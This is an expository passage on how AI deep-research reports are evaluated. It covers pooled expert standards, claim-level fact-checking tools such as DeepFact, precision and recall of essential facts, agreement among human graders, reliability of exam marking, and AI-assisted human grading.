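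Using fewer questions would by itself reorder some systems. Random sets of the same size gave a tau of 0.81, or about four reversed pairs, and random sets that also had the same mix of questions averaged 0.74, or about six reversed pairs. About one in twenty of the matched sets gave 0.56 or less, so a tau of 0.60 could be partly due to chance. The evidence that a single report inflates scores is stronger than the evidence that it distorts the ranking.

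An expert's report is therefore a sample of good practice and can't serve as an answer key. When graded against it, a system gets no credit for answering a question the expert left out, even if most other experts would have included that question. Covering half of the questions doesn't make the expert's report poor, because a retrospective review doesn't need to answer them all. Ben Avraham and colleagues expect two experts to write "distinct reports of potentially equal quality".

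### Pooling many experts

Experts may still share requirements, which an evaluator can find by pooling their reports. Wang and colleagues give some support for this. Three reports chosen at random from each type together covered 79% of the questions, and ten covered 96%. The ranking based on three reports had a tau of 0.79 with the full ranking, and the ranking based on ten had a tau of 0.95. When they split the reports of each type into two random halves and made a standard from each, tau between the two rankings averaged 0.84, and the same system came first every time. The questions also don't seem to reflect one firm's house style, since 94% of them appear in reports from at least three institutions.

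But these figures show only that the pool is large enough, and its questions may still be the wrong ones. The 96% is a share of a list drawn from the same reports. Wang and colleagues also dropped most questions that fewer than three reports addressed, and one of those may have been an important question that a perceptive analyst raised. Language models sorted the questions, and the only person who audited the sorting was the first author, a graduate student in finance. Of 297 links between a question in a report and a question on the common list, the student judged 77.8% faithful, 15.2% partly faithful and 7.1% wrong.

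Model judges applied the checkpoints fairly consistently. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.71. The GPT judge's scores were eight points lower on average, but the two judges' rankings put 42 of 45 pairs in the same order (tau = 0.87).

The student also made 300 of these decisions without seeing the judges' answers, and agreed with the DeepSeek judge on 74.3% and the GPT judge on 71.7%. The sample deliberately included many cases where the judges disagreed. Weighting the results to match the full set of decisions raises agreement to 81.3% and 78.2%.

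The judges agreed much less about whether an argument was sound. When Wang and colleagues had them look for ten general flaws, such as overstated causes, the median kappa was only 0.16. The DeepSeek judge flagged 341 places where a source wasn't good enough to support the claim, and the GPT judge flagged 25. Both flagged only eight of the same places. So the pooled standard can establish that a report compares a firm with its competitors, but not that it chose the right ones.

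Readers don't necessarily prefer the more complete report. Wang and colleagues also gave the student 20 pairs of reports, each pair on the same task. The student had a preference in 13 pairs, and in eight of those chose the report with the higher completeness score. That is close to chance, though 13 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

Longer reports also got higher scores. Doubling the length was associated with about six extra points from the DeepSeek judge and four from the GPT judge. This could mean that longer reports contain more analysis, or that the judges reward length itself. Two results support the first explanation. Deleting the passages that answered a question cut the score for that question by about two thirds, and making reports 40% longer with irrelevant or repeated text brought no measurable gain. However, the padding test used only 30 reports and could rule out only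 gains of more than about three points. It also didn't include wordy text on the right topic, the kind of padding a system would be most likely to produce. Systems that read more web pages scored slightly higher too, but they also wrote more, so their reading may not be the cause.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 59.5 points, two points ahead of GLM-5.3, but that margin is too small to be sure of. Length may have helped Claude, which wrote the longest reports. Among reports of similar length on the same task, Claude won 52% of its comparisons and GLM won 60%.

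Pooling doesn't determine how to weight the questions either. Wang and colleagues gave double weight to questions that only a minority of reports address, because they judged that these show more depth. When they instead gave double weight to questions that most reports address, tau with the main ranking was 0.73. When they counted only the questions that most reports address, tau fell to 0.60, as low as with a single source report, and GLM ranked first.

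The method also needs a pool of comparable reports. Financial analysts publish thousands in similar formats, but a retailer interested in elderly consumers in Japan might struggle to find ten. If it found them, they would probably provide a useful list of questions, such as how spending changes after 85 and who makes the purchases. The retailer would still have to decide which questions matter most and find out whether a new report answers them correctly.

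## Can a report be checked claim by claim?

A retailer can use a good list of questions to find out what a report on Japan's elderly consumers covers, but not whether its answers are correct. The usual way to test correctness is to split the report into separate claims and check them one at a time. This replaces one large judgment with many small ones, some nearly as simple as comparing a figure with the 2020 census.

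Min and colleagues established the approach in 2023 with FActScore, which breaks a long text into atomic facts, small statements that a checker can assess one by one. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, takes its evidence from the web. As Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, describe it, SAFE sends a series of queries to Google for each fact and judges the fact from the snippets of text in the search results. The basic score is precision:

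precision = claims that the evidence supports / claims checked

A report with 200 claims, 170 of them supported, has a precision of 85%.

### From a report to a score

Suppose the market report contains this passage: "Japan had 36 million people aged 65 or over in 2020. They made up 28.6% of the population, and most of them lived alone." Suppose also that the evidence supports everything except the claim that most of them lived alone.

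The checker first extracts the claims, of which there are three here. It should skip sentences like "The next section covers spending", which contain no claims about Japan. Metropolitansky and Larson, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, warn that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise the rest of the check. *FaStfact* (2025) attributes the failings of earlier methods partly to inaccurate sets of claims and partly to insufficient evidence.

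The size of a claim also affects the score. If each atomic fact counts separately, two of the three pass and precision is 67%. Huang and colleagues check whole sentences instead, because splitting sentences introduces errors, and they fail a sentence if any part of it fails. Under that rule, one of the two sentences passes and precision is 50%.

Next, the checker restores each claim's context. Nobody can check "They made up 28.6% of the population" without knowing who "they" are and which country and year the claim refers to. Those details may be several pages back, so the checker in *DeepFact* reads the whole report, whereas some earlier tools read only the text around the claim. Ben Avraham and colleagues give their checker the date so it can interpret phrases like "current status".

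The checker then needs evidence. To test citation faithfulness, it opens the cited page. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, reports that models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim. If the conclusion repeats the claim without the citation, a checker that looks for sources within the same paragraph will find none. The paper handles this by testing whether any claim that has already passed implies the repeated one.

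To test factual correctness, the checker has to run its own searches, and their wording affects what it finds. A search for "inflation dropped to 2%" tends to find pages that agree, so Ben Avraham and colleagues have their system search for "current inflation rate" instead. The system then goes through the results twice, once for passages that support the claim and once for passages that contradict it.

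A model judge compares the claim with the evidence and gives the claim a label, such as supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. This is harder when the source is long. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that existing automatic measures gave inconsistent scores to summaries with the same meaning and were less reliable on claims packed with information.

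Finally, the checker combines the labels. Ben Avraham and colleagues extract the 30 most important claims from a report and calculate

factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

The score excludes unverifiable claims and gives half credit for partially supported ones. If 15 claims are supported, four partially supported, one contradicted and ten unverifiable, the score is 17/20, or 85%. Counting the unverifiable claims in the total would lower it to 17/30, or 57%. A system that makes many obscure claims therefore does much better when unverifiable claims are excluded. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pairing of a claim with a cited source as 1, 0 or −1 and takes the average, so a claim with three citations counts three times.

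### Faithful citations to false claims

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether a citation check would detect false claims that had supporting sources. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a true claim and a reliable source for it, and a false claim on the same topic with a source that supported it. One false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles, although modern cars that use synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000. The team then gradually replaced the true claims with the false ones. The score from the citation check in Du and colleagues' benchmark stayed at about 100%, even when all 15 claims were false. The score from the team's own factuality check, which searches independently, fell roughly in line with the share of false claims.

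This result follows almost directly from the design, since the team chose sources that supported the false claims. It shows that the gap exists but not how often it occurs in real reports. Some of the false claims are also debatable. One is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, and its true counterpart is that illicit activity makes up less than 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume. The first figure is a share of the number of transactions in one currency, and the second is a share of volume across all cryptocurrencies, so an independent search would settle the matter only if the checker noticed the difference.

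Conversely, a report can cite the wrong page for a true claim. Ben Avraham and colleagues score citations by the harmonic mean of the share of verifiable claims that have a citation and the share of cited claims that their sources support. A report that cites sources for only 10% of its verifiable claims would score 18% if the sources supported all of those claims.

Of three freely available research agents scored on both measures, LangChain's had the best citation score, 15.9, and the worst factuality score, 44.6. The Smolagents agent had the best factuality score, 58.2, but a citation score of only 4.8, mainly because it rarely linked claims to particular sources. Three systems are too few to establish a pattern, but a client who chose among these by citation score would have picked the least accurate.

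A working link to a page on the right topic is even weaker evidence. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) summarizes Onweller and colleagues' study of deep research agents. Most of the agents' links worked and led to relevant pages, but the claims matched those pages much less often, and the match got worse as the agents made more searches and other tool calls.

### Can specialists tell which claims are true?

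Researchers usually test automatic checkers on claims that experts have already judged. Huang and colleagues examined how reliable these judgments are. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant fields, including public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, three deep research systems produced reports on them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The team selected about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were central to the argument or that an AI checker had doubted.

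Among the 621 claims in the test, the team hid 143 whose answers it already knew. Twenty-three were narrow statements, such as a single statistic, that clearly matched their sources. The team made the other 120 by introducing errors into genuine sentences, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. It then only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than checking an unfamiliar claim. The students knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

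The students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. A person who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were false. The students' score therefore mostly reflects how often they missed a planted error. They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120, depending on how many true claims they also misjudged. Lack of time partly explains this, because a single difficult claim can take hours to check and each student had three reports.

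Huang and colleagues then used the students' verdicts as a provisional answer key and let AI verifiers challenge it, a method they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A verifier checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its verdict and its evidence.
2. The student compares the verifier's argument with the existing one and changes the key only if the verifier's is stronger.
3. The team scores the verifier against the revised key.

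The students didn't know how good each verifier was, and the team warned them that both they and the verifier could be wrong. Over three audits with increasingly strong verifiers, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The audits also took less expert time than the students' unaided round, which accounted for 65.5% of the expert time on the test set. The last audit accounted for less than 6%.

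In the first audit, only the student or only the verifier was right on 44% of the hidden claims, and the student ended up with the right verdict on about four fifths of these. Both were wrong on another 11%, and the students corrected none of them, because auditing disagreements can't expose a mistake that both parties make. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking again, because the students returned to the same claims in every round.

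### How accurate are automatic checkers?

Huang and colleagues used the revised key to compare verifiers. The older pipelines, including SAFE, mostly match claims to search snippets. The team also adapted two general research agents, GPT-Researcher and SmolAgents, for checking. Their own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the report for context, plans a range of searches and summarizes the documents it finds. It then queries each document with detailed questions and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence. All figures below are for versions that run on GPT-4.1.

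| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |
| FIRE, the best older pipeline | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% | Negligible |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | 86.7% | 58.0% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
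| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |

About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a verifier that accepted every claim would do roughly as well as FIRE. SAFE rejects too many supported claims, because the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a document and no single snippet contains all of it. GPT-Researcher accepts nearly every supported claim but also most of the unsupported ones, because it tends to treat any source on the right topic as support.

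DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this comparison because it was the challenger in two of the three audits, so its arguments helped shape the key. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune a key to a verifier's tendencies, and they plan periodic checks by experts. On older datasets that it did not help label, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82% in Factcheck-Bench, but with only 55% of a sample from ExpertQA. Experts who re-examined 30 of the ExpertQA disagreements sided with the verifier in 28, so many of those labels may be wrong. But they re-examined only disagreements, so they would have missed any mistakes that the verifier and the labels share.

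At 83.4% accuracy, checking a report with 200 claims would produce about 33 wrong verdicts, some of them false alarms and others missed errors. The figures in the table imply that DeepFact-Eval rejects about 12% of supported claims and accepts about 23% of unsupported ones. If 180 of the 200 claims are supported, it would wrongly reject about 21 of them and catch about 15 of the 20 unsupported ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. It would give 26 wrong verdicts instead of 33 because it does worse on unsupported claims, and this report has a smaller share of them than the test set.

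These mistakes also distort the report's score. If t is the true share of supported claims, the verifier will measure about

0.88t + 0.23(1 − t) = 0.23 + 0.65t

A report in which 90% of the claims are sound would score about 82%, and one in which 80% are sound would score about 75%. A real difference of ten points shrinks to six and a half. The better report still scores higher if the verifier's error rates are the same for both, but they may differ if one report makes more technical claims. An average score doesn't help a retailer who needs to know whether one spending figure is right.

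Checking all 200 claims separately would cost about $232. Checking them in groups of ten would cut that to $42 and produce about 47 wrong verdicts. With GPT-5, a newer model, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2%, or about 26 wrong verdicts in 200.

### Missing and outdated information

A report can achieve 100% precision with a single safe statement. Precision applies only to what the report contains, so it needs a companion measure, recall:

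recall = essential facts that the report contains / essential facts on the list

To measure recall, someone has to decide which facts are essential. Ben Avraham and colleagues use an AI agent that researches the topic and turns each essential fact into a yes-or-no question. They tested the method on 20 fast-changing topics, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. A research agent wrote three reports on each topic: one with information current as of December 2025, one with sources only up to January 2025, and one with sources only up to January 2024. The table gives average scores on this recall check and on two criteria from Du and colleagues' benchmark, which compares each report with a reference report.

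| Measure | December 2025 | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (Du and colleagues) | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| Insight (Du and colleagues) | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| Essential facts (Ben Avraham and colleagues) | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

The comprehensiveness score didn't fall when the information was nearly a year old. Much of its later drop comes from a single report on the civil war in Sudan that scored zero. Without that topic, the drop between the first and last columns is 2.9 points instead of 5.2.

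The TikTok reports show why this happens. One comprehensiveness criterion is whether the report identifies the law that could ban the app, which a report based on year-old information can still do. The recall questions include whether the report gives the current deadline of 23 January 2026 and mentions the joint venture that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, agreed to in December 2025. When the reports used year-old information, the recall score for this topic fell from 96 to 50, while the insight score rose from 54 to 61.

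The recall check was bound to do well here because the agent wrote its questions from current sources, but a client who asks about a deadline does need the current one. A precision check might miss the problem, since every sentence about the law could still be true and the report would contain no claim about the joint venture.

Omissions seem to be common. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes results from GAMUT, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of long answers. Across 14 leading models, omissions were more common than fabrications. Omissions accounted for about two thirds of failures in the weakest models and more than a quarter in the strongest.

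Rubrics can overlook omissions too. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) introduced CLAIMPROBE, which breaks a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It counts invented claims and wrong attributions, and measures how many of the necessary facts the report includes. Strong systems left out key evidence and credited claims to the wrong sources even when their rubric scores stayed stable.

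Wu also replaced the part that writes the report in three existing systems, leaving the rest unchanged. The new writer extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline and drafts each section from facts that stay linked to their sources. The rate of invented claims fell to between 22% and 38% of its former level, depending on the system, and recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall report quality stayed about the same, so the quality score alone would have shown little of this improvement. CLAIMPROBE can't detect a necessary fact that the system never found, because it uses the retrieved evidence as its standard.

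### Evidence that a system found but didn't use

A reader of the finished report can't tell what the system read but ignored. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the whole research process of six systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, using the traces each one displays. They chose 100 tasks on which systems were especially likely to go wrong, so the error rates they report are higher than users would normally see.

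Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in anything the system retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited documents that didn't support them. These rates measure faithfulness to the retrieved material, so some of the unsupported claims may still be true. Zhan and colleagues also scored how much relevant evidence each system ignored, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible case. Salesforce's open-source system scored lowest, at 0.10, and Grok scored highest, at 0.48. The Salesforce system may have scored low because it retrieved less, and it had the highest rate of wrong citations.

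The systems relied heavily on what they found early, even when later searches turned up more relevant documents. They also favoured points that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. A warning that appears in only one or two good sources is therefore more likely to be left out than a point that many sources repeat.

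Early errors can also spread, because a system may plan its next search around something it invented. This happened in fewer than 2% of planned steps in the five systems whose plans the team could see. In the systems from OpenAI and Google, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the process. Someone checking the final report claim by claim would count the resulting errors as unrelated mistakes.

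### One-sided selection, bad inferences and unimportant claims

Selective reporting can mislead without any false statement. Suppose a source finds that Japanese people over 75 spend more on travel than they used to, but only if they have large savings. A report that leaves out the condition hasn't contradicted the source, and a lenient judge might pass the claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) grades such claims from 1 to 5 by how much repair they need. A claim gets 1 if the missing details don't change the message, 3 if it needs an important qualification but remains defensible, and 5 if its central message needs replacing.

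Measuring recall can reveal that a report is one-sided if the list of essential facts includes the counterevidence, but an agent that writes the list from the most common sources may have the same bias as the report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring directly whether a report discloses conflicts in the evidence, and how much effort a reader needs to trace its claims.

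Neither precision nor recall can detect a bad inference from true premises. A report might correctly state that the elderly share of Japan's population is rising and conclude that shops will have more elderly customers. The conclusion doesn't follow, because in a shrinking population the share can rise while the number falls. Checking the premise wouldn't reveal the error, though checking the conclusion might, unless it is a forecast that can't be checked yet.

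Some researchers therefore evaluate reasoning separately. *ReportLogic*, by Zhao, Huan and colleagues, introduces a benchmark for whether a report explicitly supports its claims and arguments. Ben Avraham and colleagues have one agent write probing questions about a topic and a plan for checking the answers. A second agent follows the plan, looks for outside evidence and deducts points for logical gaps or ignored counterevidence.

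To test this, they produced two reports on each of ten questions, using the same sources. One was sound, and the other was equally fluent but had planted flaws, such as circular arguments and selective evidence. The flawed reports scored about 40% lower on the reasoning check but only about 9% lower on Du and colleagues' benchmark, where several beat the sound versions. The test was small and fairly easy, with only ten pairs and deliberate flaws. An agent may find it harder to spot flaws that a capable system makes by accident.

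Precision also treats all claims alike. If a report makes 200 claims and the only false one is the spending forecast behind its recommendation, its precision is 99.5%. When Huang and colleagues chose claims for their students, they rated importance on a five-point scale, from irrelevant remarks to claims whose removal would break the main argument. An evaluator could use such ratings as weights:

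weighted precision = total weight of supported claims / total weight of all claims

But with weights of 1 to 5, the false forecast would lower the report's score by a few points at most. Recall has the same weakness if every essential fact counts equally. If a retailer has time to check ten claims, the ratings are more useful for choosing which ten.

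## How reliably can human experts grade such work, alone or with AI help?

Benchmark makers usually ask experts to judge whether a report's argument holds and whether the report suits the client, because even a perfect check of every claim wouldn't settle either question. They then use the experts' grades to test automatic graders. How far those grades can be trusted depends partly on whether a second expert would have given the same ones.

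### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two experts each check the report on Japan's elderly consumers against 100 criteria, marking each as met or unmet. They agree that 70 are met and 10 are unmet. Only the first expert marks another 10 as met, and only the second marks the last 10 as met. Their raw agreement is 80%.

But each expert marked 80 of the 100 criteria as met, so they would often have agreed even if they had handed out those verdicts at random. Both would have said "met" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "unmet" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

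kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With raw agreement of 80% and chance agreement of 68%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each expert had marked only half of the criteria as met, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

When graders give scores instead of verdicts, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the graders.

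### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Two experts can agree and both be wrong. If neither has heard of a planned change to Japanese pensions, both will pass a report that leaves it out. Kappa doesn't correct for this shared ignorance, because it removes only the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose one of two reports really is better, and each expert picks it with probability p, independently of the other. They then agree with probability

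p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts each make a yes-or-no judgment correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time, which is the rate Du and colleagues measured among their specialists. Experts who are right only 20% of the time would agree just as often. If experts share some misconceptions, even a high rate of agreement could go with poor accuracy.

Expert errors also limit how accurate an automatic grader can be shown to be. A flawless grader would match one of these experts only 80% of the time, because the expert is wrong the other 20%. A less accurate grader that shared the experts' biases, such as a preference for long reports, could match them more often.

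An automatic grader can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being better than they are. When three experts split two to one, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, but a grader that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three experts. Du and colleagues found that their model judge agreed with the experts in 71% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other in 68%. The judge could have reached 71% just by predicting the most common opinion.

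Automatic grading results are hard to interpret without a human result for comparison. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, an automatic method ranked three reports per request and matched the experts' exact order 61% of the time. A random order would match one time in six. Whether 61% is good depends on how often two experts would produce the same order.

### How much experts agree

Researchers encountered these problems before deep research systems existed, when they studied long-form question answering, in which a model answers a question with a paragraph or more. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), Krishna, Roy and Iyyer built a system that ranked first on the public leaderboard, then found that its answers were barely based on the documents it retrieved. They also concluded that human evaluation methods from other writing tasks were unreliable for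 these answers.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose the better of two answers and explain their choices. The experts considered qualities such as completeness, and no existing automatic measure predicted their preferences. Xu and colleagues recommended scoring qualities such as factuality and completeness separately instead of giving one overall score.

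In HealthBench, a benchmark of AI answers to health questions, physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa just under 0.4.

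Little of the disagreement comes from a few harsh or lenient physicians. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained about 16%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the other 82% as case-specific and largely noise, but it also includes real differences in quality between answers, on which two physicians may well agree.

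Missing information seems to matter more. A separate panel of physicians had sorted some of the requests by kind of uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where more context or clearer wording could have resolved the uncertainty, compared with 13.4% where the uncertainty lay in medicine itself and 13.2% where there was none. Perhaps physicians who don't know the right treatment can still agree that a good answer should include that uncertainty. But the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-specified requests would leave most of the disagreement in place.

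Experts who grade whole reports agree about as well as the physicians, after correcting for chance. Du and colleagues had three experts score four reports on each of 50 requests. The experts agreed on which of two reports was better 68% of the time, nine points less than the physicians' raw agreement. Chance agreement on this task is 50%, so kappa is just under 0.4, as it was for the physicians. On 13 of the 50 requests the ICC was negative, which happens when experts differ more over the same report than the reports differ from one another. Some of those negative values are probably due to chance, since each request had so few reports and experts.

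Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, reported better agreement, an ICC of 0.76 for 640 reports. That figure describes the average of the graders' scores, which is steadier than one grader's score. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A reliability of 0.76 with two graders per report implies about 0.61 for one. The graders also had an easier job than most clients would. They scored structure, presentation and bias without checking the facts thoroughly. Some of the reports also came from prompts the team deliberately weakened or made misleading, so large differences in quality were probably common. The team spent about $2,260 on at least 1,280 readings, or less than $1.80 each, which pays for little time on a report of several thousand words.

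### Exam marking

Exam boards have far more data on the same problem. In England, senior examiners agree on a "definitive" mark for selected answers, and the boards slip these answers into the batches that ordinary examiners mark, without telling them which ones they are. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, uses 16.4 million marking records from the summer 2017 exams, nearly all of them for such answers, to estimate how likely a candidate was to receive the grade that the definitive marks would give.

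The probability of receiving the "correct" grade was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, Sherwood reads the same study as showing about 74% for economics and 56% for history. An earlier study of individual exam papers found an average of just over 50% for English literature and about 85% for physics, according to the education magazine Tes in *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*.

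Most questions on mathematics papers are worth a few marks and have an objectively correct answer, while essay examiners must judge how well a candidate has made a case. Differences in marks are often small, though, and in every qualification more than 95% of candidates would receive the definitive grade or one next to it.

These probabilities depend on the grade boundaries as well as the marking. In Sherwood's example, 53, 54 and 55 are all reasonable marks for the same script, and the boundary is at 55, so the grade depends on who marks it. Wider grade bands would put fewer scripts near a boundary. Similarly, a two-point disagreement between graders can reverse the order of two AI systems that are one point apart, but it hardly matters when they are 20 points apart.

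Rhead and colleagues also found that grades were more reliable for whole qualifications than for individual papers, because errors on different questions partly cancel out. If a paper has n questions of equal value and the errors are independent and similar in size, the typical error as a share of the total falls with the square root of n. A sixteen-question paper would therefore have a quarter of the relative error of a one-question paper. This is a reason to grade a report on many criteria, but the benefit is smaller if one person applies them all, since a good first impression may raise every score. Exam boards mostly give each marker particular questions instead of whole scripts.

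Graders don't always agree with themselves either. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) describes an assessor who accidentally graded the same essay twice, on different days, and whose scores differed by one point on four of the nine criteria. That is a single essay, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time.

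### Mistakes or different needs?

People who see disagreement as error try to reduce it by training graders, clarifying the criteria and averaging several opinions. Some disagreement certainly is error. In the summer 2025 exams, reviewers found marking errors in 38.8% of the 513,045 components they re-examined, according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*. Somebody had requested these reviews, so the rate across all components is probably lower.

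Averaging experts' grades is expensive. If one grader has a reliability of 0.61, reaching 0.90 requires six graders. If each spent two days on the market report, the retailer would pay for twelve days of expert time. Averaging also reduces only the mistakes that differ from person to person, so if all six experts overlook the pension change, their average grade will miss it too.

Experts may instead disagree because both grades are reasonable. Rhead and colleagues point out that an answer can have more than one legitimate mark. Their measure is strict because the exam boards' systems record only the definitive mark. Sherwood calls a quarter of school grades "wrong", but he attributes this to marks being "fuzzy" rather than to careless marking. He suggests that a certificate could show a mark with its margin, such as 54 ± 4.

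A benchmark maker who takes this view would keep each expert's grade and what is known about the expert, instead of publishing only an average, which can hide disagreement. In one dataset that Chen and colleagues use, eight graduate students compared pairs of medical reviews on a five-step scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, and the average decided the winner. The result would be a tie if four students strongly preferred the first review and four strongly preferred the second, or if all eight had no preference. A reader choosing between the reviews would want to know which happened.

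Excluding requests that experts disagree on hides the same information. For some tests of the model judge, Du and colleagues dropped the 13 requests with negative ICCs. That makes sense if the experts were careless, because their grades would not be a meaningful standard for the judge. But if the experts wanted different things from a report, the tests left out the requests where grades should depend most on the reader.

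The HealthBench results fit both views. When a request leaves out the patient's age, one physician may picture a healthy 30-year-old and another a frail 80-year-old, and each may grade the answer correctly for the patient they have in mind. Adding the age removes the disagreement because it splits one vague task into two clear ones. Benchmark designers could likewise specify whether the market report is for a retailer choosing stock or a finance ministry planning a budget. Experts would probably agree more, but the benchmark would then measure how well a system serves that client rather than how well it handles a vague request.

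Two further checks would help separate mistakes from different needs. The first is to have experts grade the same report again after a few weeks, which would show how much each expert's own grades vary. HealthBench has no such repeats, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement among its graders comes from this variation. The second is to show each expert the other's reasons. An expert who changes a grade after seeing an overlooked source had made a mistake. If both accept the same facts and still differ, more training is unlikely to help.

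### Does help from AI improve human grading?

Early experiments tried to make long texts easier for people to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarize short sections of a book and then summarize the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the whole book. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

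Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee more accurate grades, because a critique can also persuade a grader of a flaw that isn't there. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that teams of people and AI systems often do worse than either would alone. They add that CriticGPT, a later critic model, outperformed individual people, but people working with it didn't outperform the model alone.

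Their own experiment tested a narrower task, deciding whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was accurate. It used 1,918 sentences that careful human raters had labeled. The people tested came from an online recruitment service and weren't specialists in fact-checking. An AI rater searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

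| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of the people who rated the sentence | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% |
| AI rater when confident, otherwise people with search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The majority vote was right 81% of the time, which is lower than it would have been if raters had made independent mistakes. Each sentence had between five and six ratings on average, and if five people are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Many sentences must therefore have misled several raters at once.

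Dividing the work helped because people and the AI rater struggled with different sentences. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Showing people the search results and quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that they judged about 85% of these sentences correctly.

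The type of help made a large difference. Jain and colleagues tried ten versions, which showed different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. When people saw the AI rater's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much and accepted its mistakes. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as people gained practice, even this help stopped working, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict began to make their ratings worse. Graders may therefore need different help, or none, as they gain experience.

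The PhD students in *DeepFact*, by contrast, became more accurate when they saw an AI verifier's arguments, perhaps because they knew the field and had already reached their own verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they were asked to decide before seeing it. A grader of the market report could likewise write down a judgment first, then ask an AI system for evidence against that judgment instead of a grade.

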